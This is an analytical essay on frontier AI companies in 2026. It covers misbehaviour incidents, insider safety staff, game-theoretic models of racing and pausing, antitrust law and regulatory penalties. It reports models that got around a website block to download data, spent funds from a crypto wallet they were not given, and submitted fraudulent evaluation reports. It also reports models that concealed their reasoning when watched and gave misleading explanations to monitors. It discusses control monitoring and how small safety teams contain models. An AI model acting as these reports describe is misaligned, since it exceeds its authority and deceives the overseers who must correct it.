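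Aschenbrenner thought nobody would let a company deploy an AI that people widely believed had a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Even a company that cared only about winning would therefore need an alignment solution good enough to convince everyone else, and should start investing in one early. If there were only a 50% chance of facing this obstacle, a solution would still be worth a lot of money. He expected the public's reaction to be clumsy, but intense enough to stop companies from ignoring the problem.

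One reader accepted much of this but thought governments would find development harder to regulate than deployment and would eventually have to regulate both. That was a good objection, because many of the worrying incidents of 2026 happened while companies were training or testing models, before there was any product to keep off the market.

By the middle of October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its models misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which a government website blocked a model's request for data. The model repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether its actions were ethical, then got around the block and downloaded 24 years of records on hospital beds. The AI that graded the task didn't consistently object, and marked some of the answers correct. Another model found a cryptocurrency wallet it had not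 been given and spent money from it after deciding the funds were "effectively abandoned".

Small, visible failures like these ought to worry a leader before something worse happens. But most of the incidents took place in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The model spent the cryptocurrency on June 26, and OpenAI didn't find out until September. A delay of more than two months could use up an entire lead at the short end of Plan C.

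Even when OpenAI knew about an incident, it sometimes acknowledged it only after others had reported it publicly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Reuters had revealed that OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said this wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The public pressure that Aschenbrenner counted on can't begin until the public hears about the problem.

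OpenAI changed its behaviour after the Hugging Face break-in became known in July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Staff now aim to receive an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying, and to stop the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes.

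The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. That is four times the share Anthropic's classifiers use relative to the models they protect, and twice the level that worried Leike. The comparison is imperfect because much of OpenAI's monitoring covers internal research, where no customer can switch to a cheaper rival. Still, it shows that a frightening incident can make a leading company accept computing overhead it had previously avoided.

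Anthropic reacted similarly to incidents involving its own models, and stopped training unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. In September OpenAI endorsed four California safety bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in AI's abilities. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

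OpenAI kept releasing models even after it decided on August 7 that its next one, Astra, might have reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its framework. Ten weeks later, GPT-6 Astra was the company's flagship. By early December, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI had reasons to go ahead. It had added safeguards, and Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor. He also thinks the strongest argument for building smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend computer systems against other AI. That argument is hard to dismiss while rivals keep building, but a worried leader could use it to justify continuing at almost any level of danger. Pachocki warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

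Aschenbrenner was right that incidents would make alignment a practical problem for the business. Commenting on OpenAI's pause in August, Mowshowitz argued that the industry had invested so little in alignment and oversight that the neglect was now hurting profits. But he also noted that pausing may have cost the company little at that point, or even less than carrying on, and that OpenAI had made no lasting commitment to pause. Aschenbrenner's stronger prediction, that companies would need a solution almost everyone accepted before they could deploy, has not come true so far. The leading developers have satisfied most customers and governments with better monitoring and a few weeks' delay.

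Part of the reason may be the kind of warning they received. Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents and concluded that they were chasing high scores, not pursuing a long-term scheme. Yoshua Bengio suggested that earlier training had probably rewarded cheating that the automated grader missed. A company can take this as evidence that it needs better graders and stronger containment, and keep its basic approach. Someone who expects more capable models to hide their intentions will see the same incidents as an early stage of a problem that graders and containment won't solve.

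Later warnings may also be harder to notice. OpenAI understood many of these incidents by reading the models' written reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable guide. On October 6, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation. If OpenAI publishes fewer incidents in 2027, the reason may be that its models are better aligned or that its monitors miss more incidents.

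## What can concerned staff inside a leading company achieve?

A company that starts to worry only after something goes wrong may already employ people who were worried. *Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, considers what such people could do. In its scenario, which is roughly Greenblatt's Plan D, about ten employees of an AI company seriously fear a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Their employer sometimes talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment very seriously, least of all the possibility that a model is hiding its intentions.

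### Ten people with a small budget

Shlegeris assumes that the company, like many start-ups, lets people work without asking permission. The ten concerned staff can try almost anything within their own team, but they can't slow anyone else down. If a precaution makes a colleague's job harder, the company will drop it. He imagines they have about 3% of the company's computing power and very little influence. The most they can do is make it easier for the company to put up with them than to fire them.

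Within those limits, they can collect evidence that the company's own models are dangerous, which might persuade its leaders to spend more on safety. They can add precautions that need few resources to make it less likely that an AI escapes or causes some other disaster. They can also do alignment research, in the hope of producing a model that people could reasonably trust with the rest of the work.

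Shlegeris works mainly on precautions, and he prefers methods whose complicated parts stay inside one team. For example, the ten concerned staff could probably keep checking records of how the company uses its own AI, but they could not make every engineer get their approval before starting a job.

None of this would make the company safe by the standards of a careful developer, which Shlegeris describes as wanting less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use. The ten staff are only trying to reduce a risk much larger than that.

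Far more people outside the company than inside it will share the concerned staff's views, so outsiders can do much of the work. Before the dangerous period begins, they can finish developing methods that need few staff and little computing power. The concerned staff then only have to check that a method works on the company's own models and switch it on.

If one careless company has a clear lead, Shlegeris thinks careful companies behind it should perhaps worry less about their own models and do research that the leader can use. If several companies are level and only some are careless, the ten concerned staff at a careless company should concentrate on preventing a disaster there, because the careful companies can produce research for everyone.

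### Would their colleagues put up with them?

One reader replied that Shlegeris "far overestimates" the influence and resources of such a group. Another said that ten people out of 1,000 researchers would be 1% of the staff, but thought they would more realistically get 0.3% of the computing power, because the company would value their work less than other research. A defender of the 3% figure answered that some of what the ten wanted, such as monitoring the company's own use of AI, would be easy to justify on other grounds.

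If the company spends $20 billion a year on computing (an invented figure), the disagreement is about whether the ten concerned staff get 3% of it ($600 million) or 0.3% ($60 million). Even the reader who preferred 0.3% thought it was enough for useful safety work.

The disagreement about colleagues matters more. The same reader thought the ten could do "approximately zero useful things" without making anyone else's work harder, because they would have to keep asking other teams for information and any change to a complicated system might break it. The reply was that this view relied too much on experience at Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would deal mostly with AI used inside the company. The reader conceded that the ten could probably review records of internal use after the fact, especially if the review also produced information the company wanted.

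Both sides agreed that ten well-chosen people would do much better than ten random safety researchers. At least some of the chosen ten would need more political skill than is common in the field.

Other readers pointed out that the company could shut the group out. It might keep information within separate teams, or decide that people who worry about misalignment are too much trouble to hire. If AI took over most of the research, a small trusted circle could run the most advanced project in secret, and the ten would lose their access when they most needed it.

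### The superalignment team

OpenAI's superalignment team had far better prospects than Shlegeris's ten. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 under Leike and Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes the team's aim of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be provided over four years.

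That was less generous than it sounded, because the company was growing quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and tripled it every year, while the team received 20 units a year:

| Year | Company's computing power | Team's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% |

Over the four years, the team would have had 2% of the total, which is less than Shlegeris imagined for ten people in a company that cared little about safety.

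Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to the computing power it had been promised. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment work but left less than three months later for Anthropic, where Leike had already gone.

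This counts heavily against the 3% figure. If the chief scientist couldn't get the company to keep a public promise, ten people without one should expect to achieve less. But the team did produce research that others could use. In December 2023 it published an experiment in which a weak model, similar to GPT-2, supervised the training of GPT-4. On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. The team released the code, so others could continue the work after the team was gone.

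OpenAI accepted a heavy computing burden for monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, so a frightening incident seems to have had more effect than the promise did. Concerned staff can still make a difference by having a workable method ready for when an incident makes the company want one.

### When does their evidence stop a release?

The best example of internal evidence changing a decision is from September 2026. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI's head of safety systems reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive.

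OpenAI had been less cautious with the original Astra. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that about half the time the model recognised that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

So a clearly bad result stopped one release, and the other went ahead without a clearly good one. Two cases don't establish a rule, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been easier to give up because OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. But if companies usually behave this way, concerned staff have to catch a model misbehaving to stop its release, which is much harder if the model can detect when people are watching.

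On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' most capable internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says they worried mainly that reinforcement learning can teach a model to get around its safeguards when cheating earns a higher score, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that some internal models gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

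Axios had more than two dozen anonymous sources, which is a lot for a news story, but we can't infer from them what most of the companies' thousands of employees think. The sources also disagreed about what to do. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly.

Anthropic also pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Staff who persuade a company not to sell a model may therefore achieve little if the company keeps using it for research. This is a good argument for the work Shlegeris recommends, since his ten people focus on AI used inside the company.

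The reports suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI have many more than ten worried employees. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. According to Mowshowitz, who reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But the employees did not ask either company to slow down. About a month later, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are ‘gambling with our lives’*.

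### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon worked on making models more capable, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he said neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were locked in a race. *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (Financial Express, 2026) quotes him as saying that such a "hubristic gamble" should not be launched from a private company's Slack.

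Two people still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what Coxon said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, although he considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems. Coxon's resignation made it easier to say such things in public, or at least gave people an occasion to do so.

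It is harder to show that his resignation changed what the companies did. Within days, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, but the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter had already created pressure for one.

David Robinson had more direct influence on safety. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped write the company's safety framework. He resigned around the start of October. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that releasing models and fixing problems as they appear makes periodic failures inevitable, and that those failures grow as models improve. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

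Robinson's job was close to the first task Shlegeris gives his ten people. He could show the company and the public evidence of danger, but he couldn't make OpenAI act on it. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI responded to his essay by saying it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. Robinson thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

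Safety staff who stay also face risks. Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, found the reasons they were given weak and suspected a pretext. OpenAI later said there had been a larger breach of trust but didn't explain it. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals may make other safety staff more careful about what they say.

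### Who would take the job?

In October 2026 Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, since insiders have much more information and far greater resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

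He also warns about motivated reasoning. For years he told himself that the danger was remote and that others would deal with it, because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race and tried only to make their own part of it safe.

Bengio wants some of these people to join groups such as his LawZero, to which the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He has an interest in recruiting them, but he is also offering them somewhere else to work.

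Whether a safety researcher should go depends a great deal on the replacement. Suppose that a researcher does 10 units of useful work a year inside a company and could do 6 outside (these numbers are invented):

| Who takes the job | Useful work if the researcher stays | Useful work if the researcher leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Someone almost as good, who does 8 units | 10 | 14 |
| Someone with little interest in the danger, who does 1 unit | 10 | 7 |
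| Nobody | 10 | 6 |

Leaving is better if the replacement would do more than 4 units. This fits Shlegeris's view. He usually advises against leaving a company with very few safety staff, but he doesn't apply the argument to Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable precautions in place.

Bengio's case is stronger if the 10 units are an illusion. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety work inside leading AI companies helps them sell AI, recruit idealistic researchers and reassure politicians. If the work does more harm than good, a competent successor will do the same harm, so the main benefit of leaving is what the researcher achieves elsewhere.

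A commenter replied to Ellen's post that the successor would probably be less skilled and less worried. The commenter thought worried people should even take jobs making AI more capable, because someone else would otherwise do that work about as well, and because colleagues find an engineer's fears harder to dismiss than a safety specialist's.

Scott Alexander makes nearly the opposite assumption in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. He thinks the best researchers are almost impossible to replace, so they should stay and organise. If a dozen of them threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate. They could demand that it keep its promises about outside evaluators, or refuse to build a model whose reasoning is harder to read.

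A researcher can't consistently argue both that staying does little harm because others could easily do the job, and that threatening to leave gives them influence. The threat achieves little unless they are hard to replace, and in that case their daily work is also speeding up the race. A researcher who is hard to replace has a good reason to stay only if they are prepared to use the threat.

Alexander also worries that if many concerned people resign and governments still don't stop the race, the companies will build the same systems with fewer people who care about alignment. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and that things go well 90% of the time with a pause and 50% without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 54%. If resignations raise the chance of a pause to 13% but lower the chance of success without one to 45%, the overall chance falls to 51%. If they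 lower the chance of success without a pause only to 49%, the overall chance rises slightly above 54%.

Replying in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz agrees that it would be harmful if every concerned employee left, but he thinks a few more resignations might help even if no pause follows. He also rejects the idea that building something dangerous is acceptable because someone else would build it anyway.

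Staff who leave a company can sometimes keep some access to it. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, the independent evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. METR can examine several companies and publish conclusions that an employee might have to keep private, but it sees only what the companies agree to show it.

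Employees who want to bargain with their companies may have little time to do it. Alexander expects that AI could start making human researchers obsolete as early as 2027, and a company that no longer needs them has little reason to fear a strike.

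## Can rivals cooperate when they disagree about the danger?

Staff who win an argument inside one company can slow down only that company. Slowing the others requires an agreement between companies, and some companies see little need for one. How much their doubts matter depends on what the agreement would require. A company that doesn't fear human extinction may still want to hear about a new way of stealing its models, because theft would cost it money, but it has no such reason to delay a product.

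### Agreements that need only a shared interest

Exchanging safety findings requires less of rivals than other forms of cooperation. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), several large companies do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum supports independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary arrangement for members to share information. It has published very little about how the arrangement works, so outsiders can't tell how useful it is. Meta is a member, and Zuckerberg later declined to support a slowdown, so a company can join without sharing Anthropic's fears.

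Companies can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 using their own internal safety tests. A rival has different tests and no reason to be lenient, so it may notice problems the developer missed. But, as Felstead points out, both companies tested models that were already public. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk has suggested competitors review each other's models before release. That would be more useful but would require more trust, because the reviewer would learn what its competitor was about to sell.

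Companies can agree on common standards without agreeing on how likely a disaster is. For example, a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum describes a human uplift trial in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack. But the AI Safety Index found no company that had run such a trial on its current flagship model.

### When both players see the same danger

A slowdown requires much more cooperation. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The same reasoning applies to two companies.

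Whichever developer builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If both rush or both are careful, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one rushes, the careful one's chance falls to x. If either rushes, both suffer an expected harm of c.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful company has a 25% chance of beating one that rushes. If the harm is 10, the payoffs are as follows, with Company 1's first in each pair:

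| | Company 2 is careful | Company 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 is careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Company 1 rushes** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

If the harm is 40, the game changes:

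| | Company 2 is careful | Company 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 is careful** | 60, 60 | 0, 40 |
| **Company 1 rushes** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Now each company wants to do whatever the other does. If both are careful, neither gains by rushing, but Company 1 should rush too if it expects Company 2 to rush. Cooperation now depends on each company trusting the other to be careful.

The change happens where the harm, c, equals the gain from rushing, which is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 20 in this example. Above that point, a company should be careful if it thinks its rival will be careful with a probability of more than 20/c. That threshold is 50% for a harm of 40 and 20% for a harm of 100.

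*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model in which nothing happens if nobody builds. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom, the game is a trust dilemma when the chance of doom is above W/(W + D). For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also calls the race between countries a trust dilemma.

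An agreement can become harder to keep the longer rivals wait to make it. In one version of the RAND model, each country chooses a strategy, keeps to it until AGI arrives, and also earns something each round before then. With a harm of 10, rushing alone has a net advantage of 10 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, careful development has to earn only about 1.1 more per year than rushing to cancel that advantage. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 10 more. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI is far away, but companies also find it easiest to ignore the danger then.

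### When one player sees no danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both players see the same risk. Suppose instead that Company 1 expects a harm of 40 and Company 2 expects none. Each company's payoffs, as it sees them, are:

| | Company 2 is careful | Company 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 (worried) is careful** | 60, 60 | 0, 80 |
| **Company 1 (worried) rushes** | 40, 40 | 20, 60 |

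Company 2 expects to gain 20 by rushing, whatever Company 1 does. Company 1 can see this, so it rushes too and ends up with 20 instead of 60. Company 2 thinks it gets 60 whether both rush or neither does, so it sees nothing to gain from an agreement. If moving fast also brought in revenue sooner, Company 2 would prefer the race, a situation game theorists call deadlock.

For an agreement to work, Company 2 only has to expect a harm above 20, even if it remains less worried than Company 1. Evidence that partly convinces an unconcerned company could therefore be enough, provided that the company also trusts its rival.

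Paying an unconcerned rival to be careful could work even if it is never persuaded of the danger. If Company 1 paid 25 to Company 2, Company 2 would get 85 instead of the 80 it expects from breaking the deal. Company 1 would keep 35, which is better than the 20 it would get otherwise. However, companies would then have a reason to pretend to be unconcerned, and competition law exists to prevent deals like paying a competitor to hold back.

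A conditional promise to pause may be more practical than an unconditional one, because a company that doubts the danger will expect the promise to cost it little. Suppose companies agree to pause if their models fail a test for deception, and a pause would cost each of them $5 billion. A worried company that sees a 60% chance of failure would expect the promise to cost $3 billion. An unconcerned company that sees a 2% chance would expect it to cost $100 million, and might sign to please customers or regulators.

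An unconcerned company will agree to a conditional pause only if it doesn't expect the condition to be met. It probably expects its models to become very capable soon, so a promise to stop at a certain level of ability would look like a large sacrifice. The promise also has to bind the company before anyone knows whether the condition will be met, since several companies weakened their own pledges to pause as their models improved.

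### OpenAI's promise to stop and help

OpenAI makes a much more demanding promise in its charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

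In the example above, a company that stops competing gets 20 for coming second. If both companies rush, each gets 60 minus the harm, so stopping is better only if the harm is above 40. That is twice the level at which the two companies could have agreed to be careful together. If the case-by-case agreement had the winner share enough to make second place worth 35, the threshold would fall to 25.

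Felstead objects that OpenAI's charter doesn't define "safety-conscious" or "close". OpenAI can therefore continue to compete with Anthropic without clearly breaking its promise. The clause also doesn't help if the leading developer is unconcerned about safety, because OpenAI has promised to help only a project that cares about it. An unconcerned company would be unlikely to make such a promise in return.

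### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought a credible pause would need several well-resourced companies in several countries, a way for each to check the others, and rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. In late July Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily so society could catch up, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

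Amodei turned the idea into a three-step plan on September 12. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

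The second step might include capability checkpoints, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain success rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer could develop it further. Companies might also limit how much computing power they use for training, or how much they use AI to improve AI.

Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for slower AI development the same day. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. He had already proposed an industry-wide body to test frontier models before release. Zuckerberg preferred to let each company set its own pace, and argued that consumers won't buy a dangerous product.

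Neither of the two most important governments, the US and China, helped. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The companies also kept releasing models. NDTV counted at least 10 to 12 launches or updates by the main American developers in September. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is awkward for Amodei, but it doesn't show that he was insincere. METR did much of the work around the time of his essay, so a slowdown that began in September would hardly have appeared in the figures.

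The clearest results so far are steps a company can take alone, such as giving evaluators access or accepting a delay, as Anthropic did for six weeks. The companies have not announced a joint limit on how fast any of them may develop AI.

### What would they measure?

A joint limit needs a number that everyone can check. In September Anthropic proposed three measurements and published its own figures, which Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) summarises:

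| Measurement | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| How much AI research AI does | Claude has led 26% of the work since August and takes part in more than 90% |
| How well the company oversees its AI agents | Monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000, out of more than a billion |
| How much computing power goes to safety | 6% of the computing used for AI research, during one week in July |

The second figure means that the monitors blocked more than 21,000 decisions. It doesn't include the bad decisions they missed, so a low rate could mean either well-behaved agents or poor monitoring. The third figure depends on what a company counts as safety work, so one that had promised to spend 10% could reach that share by relabelling some of its ordinary testing.

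These measurements describe how a company works. Anthropic's December paper, by Kaplan, is about how to measure what its models can do. A rule like Pachocki's, which ties capability to understanding, requires both kinds of information. But a company could stay within a limit on pretraining loss, the measure Kaplan published, and still build a much more capable agent through later training.

Outsiders would find some limits on AI almost impossible to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares these limits with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, which is why Amodei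 put them first.

### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal. One of these is an agreement between competitors to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

Felstead assesses the legal risk of four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. A company that decides on its own to pause runs little risk, because it has made no agreement with a competitor. Companies that contract with each other to pause run a high risk. The risk is somewhere in between if each company signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails a test. A pause required by law removes the risk.

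The measures that make a pause work, such as commitments, inspections and penalties, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

By September 20, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for agreeing to slow down AI, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They based their case on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver from competition law and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

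AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, calls the request "moat-digging" and suspects the companies of trying to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and think safety talks can go ahead without an exemption. Ferguson's suspicion has some basis, since a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors can release their models (*The "Safety" Cartel*).

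Other officials think the companies are exaggerating the problem. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier company with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the policy doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development. Customers and state governments could also still sue, even if the Justice Department didn't object.

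So competition law is a weak excuse for not exchanging findings or testing each other's models, but it is a good reason to be careful about a joint pause. How companies word their proposal may also matter. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes the lawyer John Bergmayer, who thinks the companies should have proposed to develop safety procedures together and treated slower releases as a side effect. Companies can also break competition law by agreeing to do too little. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they agreed not to clean up emissions more than the law required.

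### Distrust and money

Amodei left Altman's company, OpenAI, to start a rival, and Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman, sued it in 2024. Each of these chief executives may also believe that his own company is the most careful, which would give him a reason to keep going. In the example with a harm of 40, a company should rush if it thinks its rival is only 40% likely to keep a promise.

Inspection can make up for some of this distrust if the executives trust the inspector. Suppose a careful company always passes an inspection and a company that is secretly rushing passes 20% of the time. If a rival was 40% likely to be careful before the inspection, passing raises that to 77%, which is well above the 50% needed.

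Rivals may not trust each other's evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR takes no money from AI companies, and companies also pay their own financial auditors. Still, it would help if a company's rivals had to approve its evaluator.

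Money is harder to deal with. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors will want better models in return. Amodei argues that a company would keep its commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown because its rivals would slow down too. The companies could also keep selling their existing models. But this addresses only the fear of losing customers to another member of the agreement. It doesn't help a company that has borrowed money expecting much better models soon.

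### Developers outside the agreement

Customers could also switch to a developer that hasn't signed the agreement. Ten Chinese companies released 16 models in September, according to a Nikkei count reported by NDTV. If outsiders are six months behind and the agreement's members halve their speed, the outsiders catch up in a year. They might take longer if they have been learning from the members' models, because the slowdown would leave them less to copy. A limited slowdown is therefore possible without every developer, but the members' lead shrinks as it continues.

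Amodei wants to protect that lead with controls on chip exports, tighter security and a crackdown on copying. These measures would give the members more time but also make China less likely to believe the slowdown is about safety. The New Indian Express points out that in the model of Roussel and colleagues, described earlier, a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The newspaper also notes that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. Sharing that information would require very little of a Chinese developer, which presumably doesn't want its own agents breaking into other people's computers either.

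## Can governments require what a leader would not choose?

A government can make a developer follow a safety rule that the developer would never have agreed to in a deal with its rivals. The government can do this without convincing the company that AI is dangerous, as long as breaking the rule would hurt the company more than following it.

Without a law, a company adopts the method only when d × L is larger than T, as in the first section. Here d is the drop it expects in the chance of catastrophe, L is the loss, and T is the method's cost. Suppose a law adds a penalty F, and a company that skips the method has a chance q of paying it. The company then adopts the method when d × L + q × F is larger than T. A company that denies the danger sets d at zero, so it adopts the method only when the expected penalty, q × F, is larger than T.

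Penalties under enacted laws vary widely. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *Article 93*.

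Suppose a company sells $50 billion of AI a year, a fifth of it in the EU, and a safety method costs $1 billion a year (these figures are invented).

| Penalty | Size | How likely the penalty must be before the method pays |
|---|---|---|
| New York's highest fine | $3 million | The method never pays, even if the fine is certain |
| The EU's highest fine | $1.5 billion | 67% |
| A year without EU sales | $10 billion | 10% |

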